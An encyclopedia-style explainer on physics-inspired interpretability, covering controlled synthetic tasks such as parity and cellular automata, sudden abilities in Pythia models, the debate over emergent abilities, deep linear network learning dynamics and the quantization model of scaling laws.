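# Physics-inspired interpretability: studying how neural networks learn in controlled toy environments

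## What a controlled learning environment is

Physics-inspired interpretability is a branch of AI research that uses small, deliberately simplified experiments to study how neural networks learn. Interpretability researchers try to explain what a network does from what goes on inside it. Those in the physics-inspired branch work mostly with controlled learning environments, which are training setups where they know how all the data was produced and can change each factor separately. A typical setup trains a small network on an artificial task, such as clock arithmetic or an invented grammar. The researchers record how the network's weights, internal representations and abilities change during training (its learning dynamics) and look for the mechanism behind an ability as it appears.

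### Neural networks and how they learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next.

Training sets the weights. It needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the correct ones, and a rule for reducing it. The usual rule is gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. These slopes together form the gradient, and every weight then takes a small step downhill:

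new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For example, suppose a network has a single weight *w* that multiplies its input, and one training example with input 2 and correct output 6. At *w* = 1 the network outputs 2, and the loss, measured as squared error, is 16. The slope of the loss there is −16, so with η = 0.05 the weight moves to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. Further steps bring *w* close to 3. Training a large language model uses essentially the same procedure with hundreds of billions of weights.

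A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss for one prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was 1/2, and about 4.6 if it was 1/100.

Most language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector, a list of numbers that successive layers revise. Attention moves information between tokens. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, then turns the match scores into shares that add up to one. It averages the values according to these shares and uses the result to update the current token's vector. In "The keys on the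 table were", giving "keys" a large share when the current token is "table" would help the model predict a plural verb. Each layer has several attention heads that carry out this process, followed by a small ordinary neural network that processes each token's vector separately.

Training data can be natural, such as web pages and photographs, or synthetic, meaning generated by a known rule or program. Nobody can write down the full rule behind natural data. *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (Zhang, Backurs and colleagues) uses a synthetic task in which a transformer follows a chain of assignments, such as *a* = +1, *b* = −*a*, *c* = *b*, and must find the value of each variable. The experimenters choose the length of the chains, so they can test the network on chains they know are longer than any in its training data.

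With web data, researchers lose that certainty. In March 2023, on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), the machine learning theorist Sébastien Bubeck gave an example from testing GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. GPT-4 knew a code that Google had hidden in its BIG-bench test collection so that researchers could tell whether a model had trained on it.

### Toy models and the Ising model

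The term "toy model" comes from physics, where it means a model that deliberately leaves out most of a system to isolate one phenomenon. The standard example is the Ising model of magnets. Iron holds a magnetisation when cold and abruptly loses it above the Curie temperature. A sudden change in a system's state as some quantity passes a threshold is called a phase transition. Wilhelm Lenz devised the model in 1920 to describe this transition in magnets and gave it as a problem to his student Ernst Ising.

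The Ising model is a grid in which every site carries a spin *s*, equal to +1 or −1, that stands for an atomic magnet pointing up or down. Only neighbours interact. In the simplest version, with no outside magnetic field, the energy of an arrangement is

E = −J Σ *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs and J is a positive constant. A pair that agrees lowers the energy by J, and a pair that disagrees raises it by J. At temperature T an arrangement has a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant, so cold favours agreement and heat makes all arrangements nearly equally likely. Temperature is the controlled variable, the factor the experimenter sets. The average spin is the observable, the quantity to measure.

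The Ising model omits nearly everything about iron, including quantum mechanics, crystal defects, interactions beyond nearest neighbours, and the ability of atomic magnets to point in any direction. Yet a large two-dimensional grid still has a sharp transition at kT ≈ 2.27J. Most spins line up below that temperature, and the average spin is zero above it.

Rudolf Peierls explained the ordered state in 1936. If an island of down spins forms among up spins, its boundary of length L adds an energy of 2JL, which makes the island less likely by a factor of e^(−2JL/kT). But the number of possible shapes for the island grows with L, roughly as 3^L at most. When T is low, the probability of each shape falls faster than the number of shapes grows, so large islands almost never form and the grid stays magnetised. At high temperature the grid is disordered. The argument does not use quantum mechanics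 or crystal defects, which is why a model without them can still produce the transition.

Some simplifications, though, remove something essential. In his 1924 thesis, Ising solved the model for a single row of spins and found no phase transition. In a row, an island of reversed spins has only two ends, so reversing a long stretch takes no more energy than reversing a short one, and any amount of heat breaks up the order. Ising wrongly concluded that the model has no transition in higher dimensions either. The transition requires at least a second dimension, and nothing in the one-dimensional solution indicated this.

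### Simplifying the network, the data or both

Physicists can simplify their theories, but nature supplies the data. In AI, as Ziming Liu, in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026), points out, the researcher controls both. Liu, an assistant professor at Tsinghua University with a doctorate in physics from MIT, therefore treats the simplicity of the network and the simplicity of the data as separate choices, which gives four combinations:

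- Simple network, simple data. Much of the mathematical theory of machine learning belongs here, because theorems need strong assumptions about both. Liu's example is research on how sparse attention emerges, that is, how attention comes to concentrate on a few tokens. The aim is a quantitative account, if possible in formulas.
- Complex network, simple data. Here researchers train a realistic language model on tasks of their own design. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu's "Physics of Language Models" is the main example.
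- Simple network, complex data. This resembles traditional science. A researcher who suspects that some measurements have a symmetry can fit them with a network that has the symmetry built in. A good fit suggests that the data have it too.
- Complex network, complex data. This is mainstream AI, such as a large language model trained on web text.

Liu counts every combination except the last as a toy model. The term "controlled learning environment" is narrower because it requires data from a known source. A tiny network trained on ordinary photographs is a toy model but not a controlled learning environment, because nobody knows the rule behind the photographs.

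An example from Liu's supervision of a student shows why it helps to simplify the network and the data separately. An image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, behaved oddly. The student reproduced the behaviour with a very simple network on two-dimensional points, but could not tell whether the cause was the same because both the network and the data had changed. Liu advised keeping the original network and cutting the data to ten images, one per class.

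### What makes networks easier to study than nature, and what does not

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) describes a learning system by four components: the architecture, the data, the task (which fixes the loss) and the rule for updating the weights. An experimenter has direct access to all four. Physicists had to infer the planets' equations of motion from observation, but a network's equation of motion is written in its training program. The experimenter can also record every weight, activation and gradient at every step.

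Liu makes a similar case in *What's the difference* (2026). A neural network is a closed system whose parts and outer limits are known in advance, whereas physicists had to wait for microscopes and telescopes and still cannot be sure that the smallest particles they know of are the smallest that exist. Unlike an astronomer studying a galaxy, an experimenter can also train the same network again from different random starting weights, or change one property of the data and keep the rest fixed.

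Only researchers who have a model's weights get these advantages. *Large Language Models* (2023), a set of lectures for readers from physics, argues that a model should be far easier to understand than a brain, partly because its microscopic workings are fully known. A footnote adds that OpenAI was keeping GPT-4's weights and even its design parameters confidential. Cost is another limit, and Liu concedes that universities cannot afford to train the largest models.

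Neural networks are hard to understand even with full access to them. Simon and colleagues attribute this to complexity: the weights influence one another, the dynamics are nonlinear, and small changes in settings such as the learning rate can subtly alter the course of training. Natural data add a second difficulty. A researcher can inspect every photograph in a dataset and still be unable to write down a function from pixel values that separates cats from dogs. Synthetic data remove this second difficulty, but the complexity of training remains.

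Researchers must also choose what to look at. Neurons and weights are well defined, but the boundaries between circuits (sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation) are less clear. Liu writes of the question of how to connect what happens at one level with what happens at the next, "I still have no clue how to answer this question."

### How the programme took shape

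Physicists have studied neural networks for decades. Simon and colleagues trace this work to John Hopfield's in 1982 and Elizabeth Gardner's in 1988, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics recognised the connection between the two fields. The object of study changed in the 2020s, as language models acquired abilities that nobody had designed into them.

In February 2023 Microsoft Research published *Physics of AI*, a talk by Bubeck, who led its machine learning foundations group. Bubeck proposed studying deep learning roughly as physicists study reality, with controlled experiments and toy mathematical models. The motive was emergence, the abrupt appearance of a capability as a model or its training data grows. In the Microsoft Research podcast a month later, Bubeck compared large language models to a waterfall that flows in summer and freezes in winter. Stones and algae make it too hard to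 work out the phases of water by watching the waterfall, so a small experiment with pure water is needed.

Bubeck used the LEGO task as an example of a controlled environment, but even its clean results are open to interpretation. By Bubeck's account, a network trained only on equations with three variables failed on four or five, while a network also trained on Wikipedia could solve them. He argued that diverse data had forced the second network to find unifying principles. In the paper, Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that pretraining, the long first stage of training on broad data, helped only by giving the weights a good starting point, not by providing deep knowledge. The comparison alone can't show which explanation is right, because training on Wikipedia would change both the network's starting weights and what it had learned.

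Allen-Zhu's series applied the same idea to language models with realistic designs. The abstract of the 2024 ICML tutorial *Physics of Language Models* divides intelligence into dimensions such as language structure, knowledge and reasoning, and describes separate synthetic pretraining data for each. The researchers vary the amount, type, difficulty and format of the data. They also use probes, which are simple classifiers that test whether a network's internal activity contains a given piece of information. Their stated goal, an ambitious one for synthetic tasks, is to find laws that hold for all language models instead of facts about one version of GPT or Llama.

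A later instalment, Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1*, gives a practical reason for using controlled environments. When university-scale projects compare network designs by training models of around 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of natural text, random noise often dominates the results. Controlled tasks can isolate one ability at a time.

A third strand grew up around Hidenori Tanaka, who trained as a physicist and leads a group at NTT Research, the Silicon Valley research arm of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT. Tanaka moved the group to Harvard's Center for Brain Science in March 2022, and a joint programme in the "physics of intelligence" followed there in April 2024. In April 2025 NTT Research made the group a separate unit (NTT Research, 2025). Its mission includes building "systematically controllable spaces" for AI, an idea borrowed from experimental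 physics, and observing step by step how models learn in them. Several of the group's earlier papers use synthetic tasks, such as image generation and finding paths through a graph. The work has since widened, and the 2026 conference papers listed in NTT Research's *How Do AI Systems Form Beliefs, Organize Knowledge, Learn More Efficiently* (2026) deal with large language models, including how they represent emotions and how several of them reach a biased consensus in debate.

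In April 2026, Simon and colleagues named the more mathematical side of this work "learning mechanics". They want a theory that predicts coarse quantities, such as the loss or the order in which a network learns the parts of a task, and they argue that the pieces of such a theory already exist. Liu distinguishes this kind of theory from a physics of AI in which researchers catalogue phenomena first and address rigour later. In practice the two overlap, and both use synthetic data. In *Towards a Science of AI*, a 2026 talk at the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics, Maissam Barkeshli proposed using synthetic data of adjustable complexity to better understand how AI systems work.

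### Relation to mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the larger and better-known field, reverse-engineer trained networks to find features (internal representations of particular concepts) and the circuits that connect them. Physics-inspired work is mostly about how such mechanisms form. Simon and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics. Researchers can use mechanistic interpretability to work out what a component means, but it remains largely qualitative. Learning mechanics is quantitative but too low-level to deal with meaning on its own.

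Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticize most mechanistic interpretability for describing the computations a model performs without explaining why they developed. Most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in its training. A researcher who finds a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, typically does not know whether it also exists in the next larger version, or in the same model trained from different random starting weights. An account of the training process would apply to every model that process produces.

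The physics of AI and interpretability still overlap. Interpretability researchers produced some of the best-known results on how mechanisms form, including the finding that induction heads appear abruptly early in training. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Liu thinks enough of the physics of AI is new to justify a separate name, but would be happy to call it interpretability if that word also covered the study of training.

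Biderman and colleagues argue that the history of a mechanism matters even to someone who only cares about the finished model, because knowing it allows developers to intervene during training, before an unwanted behaviour is established. They cite earlier work by Biderman and others on memorisation, the word-for-word storage of training text. In that work, researchers could forecast what a large model would have memorised by the end of training more accurately from partly trained versions of the same model than from fully trained smaller models.

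## How a controlled learning experiment is designed

Most controlled experiments on neural networks follow the same procedure. Researchers pick a phenomenon, such as an ability that appears suddenly, and write a program that generates training data with known correct answers. They decide what to measure, change one factor while keeping the others fixed, and repeat each run with several random seeds. A seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers then use the results to form a hypothesis about the mechanism and test it by altering the network itself.

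In *Physics of AI – How to Begin* (2026), Liu states the aim as a question: "What models, on what data, exhibit what phenomena?" Liu counts the loss and the rule for updating the weights as part of the model, to leave more room for data and phenomena, which AI researchers often overlook.

### From a phenomenon to a tested explanation

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied small transformers whose loss hardly moves for a while and then drops suddenly. Their main task is a moving sum. The network reads sixteen numbers between 1 and 16. It must output the first number, then the sum of each neighbouring pair, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. If the input starts 5, 9, 14, the output starts 5, 14, 6. Because the rule is so simple, the researchers know both what the network should output and that, for each sum, it should attend to the two numbers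 being added.

Choosing observables is harder. Liu calls it a chicken-and-egg problem, because researchers find phenomena by measuring things but need some idea of the phenomenon to know what to measure. One of Liu's suggestions is to imagine being the model, work out how to solve the task, and check whether the network does the same. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that went to the correct positions. It rose from near 0 to about 0.8 during training, and was already climbing while the loss was almost flat.

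Synthetic data make it easier to change one factor at a time. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) kept the task, model and training procedure fixed and changed only the mix of easy and hard problems. Researchers can also measure when a model learns each token in natural text, but they can hardly change the text's difficulty without changing something else too.

When a phenomenon appears, Liu first asks whether it is caused by the data or the model, which for Liu includes the random seed. The quickest way to find out is to change each in turn and see whether the phenomenon persists. Liu considers a phenomenon understood if predictions broadly match the results of new experiments. How closely they must match depends on the researcher. Liu sometimes accepts the right trend but at other times wants the numbers to agree too.

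*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference between the two standards. The paper derives a formula for how long a very simple attention model stays on its loss plateau, which predicts that doubling the input length roughly doubles the time on the plateau. Simulations of the simple model agreed almost perfectly. In ordinary two-layer transformers, which are more realistic, doubling the length multiplied that time by only about 1.7, so the formula predicted the trend but not the exact relationship.

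A correct prediction can still leave the cause uncertain. In the moving-sum task, attention improved before the loss fell, but both could have been effects of something else. So Gopalani and Hu changed the attention directly during training. The network learned sooner when they multiplied the attention on the correct positions by ten, and much later when they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2.

Liu (2025), in *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, recommends toy models small enough to run in a single notebook on an ordinary processor. Liu considers fully understanding the toy model the hardest step, and complains that researchers tend to abandon a model once it has given them the result they wanted.

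### Sudden abilities in Pythia

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates why language models acquire some abilities suddenly, following most of this procedure. The researchers began with real language models and then built synthetic tasks to test their explanation.

The language models came from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved many partly trained versions, called checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs of each. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) produced nine of the ten runs at each size for *PolyPythias* by repeating the original training with new seeds. Each run lasted 143,000 steps and left 154 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart for most of training.

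In the copying task, a model sees a string of digits followed by the same string without its last digit, and has to supply that digit. The researchers counted a model as able to copy if it ranked the correct token first. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million weights did, but at different times, and larger models learned earlier on average. Three other tasks gave similar results: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

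In each case, the probability of the correct token stayed low and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. Over the same interval, several attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on particular tokens. In the copying task, for example, one head began attending to the previous token and another to the token the model needed to copy.

To test whether these attention patterns caused the jump, the researchers copied them, one head at a time, from the later checkpoint into the last one before the jump, leaving everything else unchanged. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the correct token's probability, then copied the patterns of the top sixteen together. This recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance, so the earlier model could already do most of the computation but was attending to the wrong tokens.

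This is good evidence for a bottleneck in attention, though it brings the ability forward by only one checkpoint, or at most 1,000 steps. The researchers also picked the sixteen heads by their effect on the same prompt they used for the final test, which makes a large effect more likely. They attribute the differences between runs to the models' starting weights, but each new seed in van der Wal and colleagues' runs also changed the order and grouping of the training text, so the comparison can't separate these two sources of randomness.

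### Isolating the cause with a parity task

Nobody can write down the correct attention pattern for natural text, and nobody can make the pattern harder while leaving the rest of the text alone. Baherwani and colleagues therefore designed a task in which they set the pattern themselves. The network reads a row of S random bits and must output another row of S bits. Each output bit is the parity of s of the input bits, meaning that it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. A matrix A of zeros and ones determines which input bits matter, with one row for each output bit:

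output = A × input (mod 2)

The researchers mostly used S = 16 and s = 3. Suppose the first row of A has its three ones in columns 2, 5 and 11, and the input is

0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 0 0 1

Bits 2 and 5 are 1 and bit 11 is 0. They add up to 2, which is even, so the first output bit is 0. Flipping bit 11 would change this output bit to 1, while flipping any of the thirteen bits outside the row's three positions would not change it. The network is not given the matrix, so it has to find the right three positions from examples, and do the same for the other fifteen rows.

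A network can predict parity better than chance only if it uses every relevant bit. If it uses bits 2 and 5 but misses bit 11, its loss on that output stays at about 0.69, because the missing bit reverses the answer half the time. This makes the task a good test of whether finding the right positions is the hard part.

A transformer with one layer and eight attention heads learned the task in jumps. The overall loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply each time the network learned one row of the matrix. During one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads shifted from nearly uniform attention to attending to the correct positions for a single row. Networks with different seeds learned the rows in different orders. The synthetic task therefore reproduced both the suddenness and the randomness of the Pythia results.

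The researchers then varied the number of input bits and how many of them each output depended on. With 8 input bits, the network could learn any version of the task. With 16, it struggled when each output depended on about half of the bits. With 32, it almost always failed within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them. The number of possible patterns roughly explains why. There are 560 ways to choose 3 positions out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8 out of 16, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32, but only one way to choose all of them.

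A longer input also means more rows to learn, so these results don't isolate the effect of input length. A second task avoids this problem by using cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells that change step by step. Each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, however long the row is. Longer rows again kept the network on its plateau for longer, and with 512 cells it made no progress in 10,000 training steps. Changing the number of colours or rules mostly didn't affect the plateau, unless the task became too hard to learn.

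Even this comparison changes more than one thing. The researchers kept the number of tokens in each training step fixed, so longer rows meant fewer examples per step. If they had fixed the number of examples instead, longer rows would have increased the number of tokens per step.

### Supplying the correct attention pattern

The correct pattern in the parity task is the matrix A, so the researchers could give that pattern to the network. They added a bonus to the match scores of the correct positions before each head turned its scores into shares of attention. When there were 16 input bits and each output depended on 8 of them, an ordinary network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while a network with the bonus learned the task in under 1,000. In the automaton task, the same kind of help shortened the plateau to about 100 steps, however long the row was.

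The intervention shows that the network was large enough to solve the task and could learn to compute parity quickly once its attention was on the right bits. But a hint this strong might speed up learning even if attention were only one of several obstacles. Gopalani and Hu ran a control for this in their moving-sum task by giving a new network some of the final weights of a fully trained one and training the rest from scratch. The plateau disappeared when they used the trained attention weights, but remained when they used the trained weights of the small network that follows attention or of the layer that turns tokens into vectors.

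Baherwani and colleagues also compared network designs and found that the best one depended on the kind of pattern the network had to find. They suggest that each attention head searches for a pattern separately, in which case more heads should help even if each is smaller. When they divided a fixed total width among up to 128 heads, a network with 128 tiny heads learned the parity task quickly but was slower on the automaton task, probably because tiny heads have little room to store information about which rule is in force. MLP-Mixer replaces attention with a learned way of mixing positions that stays the same for every input. It learned the parity task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the automaton task.

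### Seeds, shortcuts and single prompts

Results from a few random seeds can be misleading when some runs succeed and others fail. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 transformers of each size to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than they saw in training. At many sizes, the networks split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful networks grew gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one network at each size could see either smooth improvement or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

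Ten runs per size, as in the Pythia experiments, are enough to show that timing varies but give only a rough estimate of how often a model succeeds. If each run had an 80% chance of learning to copy, all ten would succeed about one time in nine. The parity sweeps averaged only three runs per setting, so they show the broad pattern better than the exact point where the task becomes unlearnable.

A network may also find the right answer in a way the researchers didn't intend. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example from a task in which transformers must judge whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. In the original data, the number of rules had a correlation of 0.277 with the answer, so a network could beat chance just by counting them. The researchers added pairs of problems that looked almost identical but had opposite answers,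 which reduced the correlation to 0.019.

The parity task avoids this kind of shortcut because knowing only some of the relevant input bits gives no information about the answer. The copying prompt for Pythia does allow a shortcut. It ends in 8 and the correct answer is 9, so a model that counted would also get it right. The heads that attend to the previous token and to the token to be copied are better evidence of copying than the answer alone.

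That copying task also consisted of a single prompt. Baherwani and colleagues tested one prompt at a time because the model learned to answer different prompts at different stages of training, and combining them would have blurred the jumps. They later compared several copying prompts in the 410-million-weight models to see whether the same heads mattered for each. When they listed the sixteen most important heads for each of two prompts, about 23% of all the heads on either list were on both, compared with about 5% for heads chosen at random. In one run, the overlap was barely above chance.

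The comparison included only the seven of ten runs that had learned to answer every prompt in it, although all ten had passed the original test. Success on one prompt therefore overstates how reliably these models can copy, and a model does not necessarily acquire the general ability when it first succeeds on that prompt.

### Do sudden jumps come from the measure?

The choice of measure can make gradual progress look sudden. The debate about this began with comparisons between models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. By this definition, nobody could predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating from small models.

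Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that these jumps mostly came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the answer counts only if every token is correct. If errors are independent, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

If a model gets each token right with probability p, its accuracy on a five-token answer is about 3% when p is 0.5, 33% when p is 0.8, and 77% when p is 0.95. Steady progress on single tokens can therefore look like a sudden gain in ability. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, performance rose smoothly with model size. Small test sets can also make gains look sudden, since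 a model that is right once in a thousand tries will usually score zero on a hundred questions. With more test questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance.

Later work found jumps that this argument doesn't explain. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tracked models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and on a similar Chinese exam. Accuracy stayed at the level of guessing until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. The probability that the models gave to the correct answer, a continuous measure, followed the same pattern. The Brier score, which is also continuous, started to improve earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a model is getting better at the task. Zhao and colleagues also still saw their two groups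 of networks when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

Averages can have the opposite effect and hide real jumps. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, point out that if a model learns many things suddenly but at different times, its average loss can still fall smoothly. They grouped training examples by when and how each one's loss changed. In an addition task, this separated the digit positions. Splitting the loss changes further by the direction the weights had moved also revealed when the network learned to carry a digit.

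*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all of the reported jumps. Researchers do not yet know which of the remaining jumps reflect a real change in the model's mechanism.

Baherwani and colleagues plotted the probability of the correct token instead of using all-or-nothing scoring. Probability is continuous, but it can still make a change look more sudden than it is. A model gives each token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token's score rises steadily past the other tokens' scores, its probability stays near zero, climbs quickly and then levels off near one. The attention measurements are therefore important as evidence from inside the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for such evidence, varying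 the prompts and accounting for task difficulty.

The evidence for the explanation is strongest in the synthetic tasks, where the researchers knew the correct attention pattern and could supply it throughout training. In Pythia they could only use patterns from a later checkpoint, and they tested only simple abilities in models with fewer than a billion weights. The correct positions in the parity and automaton tasks are also the same for every input, whereas a language model that copies text has to find the right place from the words themselves. Baherwani and colleagues say that patterns that depend on the input may behave differently, and that it is unknown whether their findings hold for larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

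## Models of learning that can be solved with mathematics

Experiments like the one on the parity task can show that a network learns in jumps and what makes the jumps happen sooner. In some simpler models, researchers can calculate the course of training from the equations and see exactly which assumptions produce a jump.

### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network is an ordinary network without the nonlinear functions between its layers. With two layers, its output is

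output = W₂W₁*x*

where *x* is the input and W₁ and W₂ are matrices (tables) of weights. Multiplying the two matrices gives a single matrix, so a one-layer network could compute exactly the same thing. The second layer does change how the network learns, because the output now depends on products of weights, and the slope for each weight in one layer depends on the weights in the other.

Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved the equations for this kind of training in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013). In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), they used the solution to study how children learn categories. Their simplest example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Given an item, the network must output its properties, such as whether it can move, fly or swim.

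Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits the correlations between items and properties into separate patterns. Here the first pattern describes the average item, the second separates animals from plants, and the other two separate the bird from the fish and the tree from the flower. Each pattern has a strength *s*, its singular value, which is larger when the pattern accounts for more of the data.

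The solution rests on four assumptions:

- The inputs are whitened, meaning that they are uncorrelated and vary equally.
- The learning rate is small enough to treat training as a smooth process.
- The weights start small and lined up with the patterns, so that learning one pattern doesn't disturb another.
- The weights start balanced, with both layers carrying each pattern equally strongly.

Each pattern then has its own equations. Let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the strengths with which the two layers carry a pattern, and let *a* = *w*₁*w*₂ be its strength in the network's output. The network has fully learned the pattern when *a* = *s*. Gradient descent changes the two layers at the rates

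τ d*w*₁/dt = *w*₂(*s* − *a*)

τ d*w*₂/dt = *w*₁(*s* − *a*)

Here t is time, counted in passes through the training data, and τ sets the timescale. It equals 1/(Pη), where P is the number of training examples and η the learning rate. Layers that start balanced stay balanced, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ both equal √*a*, and the rate of change of their product is

τ d*a*/dt = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

The factor *a* makes learning slow at the start, when the network has hardly any of the pattern, and the factor (*s* − *a*) makes it slow again at the end. Starting from a small value *a*₀, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

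a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

The network has half learned a pattern when *a* = *s*/2, which happens at time (τ/(2*s*))·ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1). With *a*₀ = 0.01, this is about 0.75τ for a pattern of strength 4 and 2.3τ for one of strength 1. At 1.2τ the network has learned 97% of the strong pattern and only 10% of the weak one, so learning appears to happen in two stages.

Smaller starting weights make the stages more pronounced because they lengthen the plateau but not the climb that follows. If *a*₀ is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the half-way time for the weak pattern doubles to 4.6τ, but the climb from 10% to 90% still takes 2.2τ.

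A network with one layer does not learn in stages. Its error on every pattern shrinks by the same fraction in each unit of time, so it has learned half of each pattern after about 0.7τ, whatever the pattern's strength. The stages in this model therefore come entirely from multiplying one layer's weights by another's.

Broad distinctions usually account for more of the data than fine ones, so a deep linear network learns to tell animals from plants before it learns to tell birds from fish. Between these two stages, it wrongly treats salmon as partly able to fly. Suppose a score of 1 means that an item can fly and 0 that it can't. The average pattern contributes 0.25 to the salmon's score because one item in four can fly, and the animal–plant pattern adds another 0.25 because one animal in two can. Until the network learns the bird–fish pattern, which subtracts 0.5, the salmon's score can reach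 0.5, although no training example describes salmon as able to fly. Saxe and colleagues compare this mistake to young children's belief that worms have bones.

They also calculated when noise hides a category completely. In a table of 1,000 objects and 1,600 features with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the network can learn a category only if the number of objects in it times the number of features they share exceeds √(1,000 × 1,600), or about 1,265. It can therefore learn a category of 40 objects that share 40 features (a product of 1,600), but not one of 30 objects that share 30 features (900).

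### Where the assumptions fail

Language models violate all of these assumptions to some degree. A linear network can't compute parity. Words in natural text are correlated and differ enormously in frequency. The starting weights are random, not aligned with patterns in the data. Developers rarely use plain gradient descent, and most use Adam or a variant, which adjusts the size of each weight's step according to its recent gradients.

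The size of the starting weights strongly affects how a network learns. Simon and colleagues illustrate this by training a network of 200 units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights had to grow to compensate, and they gathered around the directions of the three units. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights hardly moved, even though the loss fell. Theorists call the second kind of training lazy and the first, in which the S-curve appears, rich.

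Still, some of the behaviour also appears in nonlinear networks, which often learn simple functions before complicated ones. Saxe and colleagues reproduced the order in which an earlier nonlinear network had learned to distinguish animals and plants. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) uses linear networks as building blocks in a theory of networks with ReLU, the nonlinear function that replaces negative values with zero.

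Lazy training leads to a second family of solvable models. If the weights barely change, the output is approximately its starting value plus the sum of each weight's change times a fixed slope. Training then becomes linear regression, the fitting of a weighted sum, on features that never change. Theorists can calculate how well such a model will do on new examples from the statistics of the data. The calculations reproduce double descent, in which the error on new data falls, rises and falls again as a model grows, and the smooth improvement with size described below. A 2026 paper by Harvard physicists in the *Journal of Statistical Mechanics* presents a solvable model of regression with very many variables.

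Regression doesn't model feature learning, so it tends to overestimate how many examples a real network needs. It may describe fine-tuning better. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models are close to the lazy regime when developers adjust them after pretraining.

### The quantization model

As language models grow, their average loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power of the number of weights N:

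loss ∝ N^(−α)

The exponent α is small. If α is 0.083, doubling the number of weights lowers the loss by about 6%, and halving the loss takes about 4,200 times as many weights. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to reconcile these smooth curves, called scaling laws, with the sudden appearance of individual abilities.

They assume that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, or quanta, such as a fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. A network has either learned a given quantum or not. It learns the most useful ones first, and the frequency with which prediction calls on the *k*th quantum is proportional to 1/*k*^(1+α). After a network has learned the first *n*, the loss it could still remove is proportional to the total frequency of the rest:

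Σ 1/*k*^(1+α) over all *k* > *n* ≈ *n*^(−α)/α

If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, *n* is proportional to N, and the removable loss falls as N^(−α). Adding training data helps less. If a network needs some minimum number of examples of each quantum, *n* grows only as D^(1/(1+α)), where D is the number of training examples, and the removable loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). For α = 0.4, doubling the network's size cuts the removable loss by 24%, and doubling the data cuts it by 18%.

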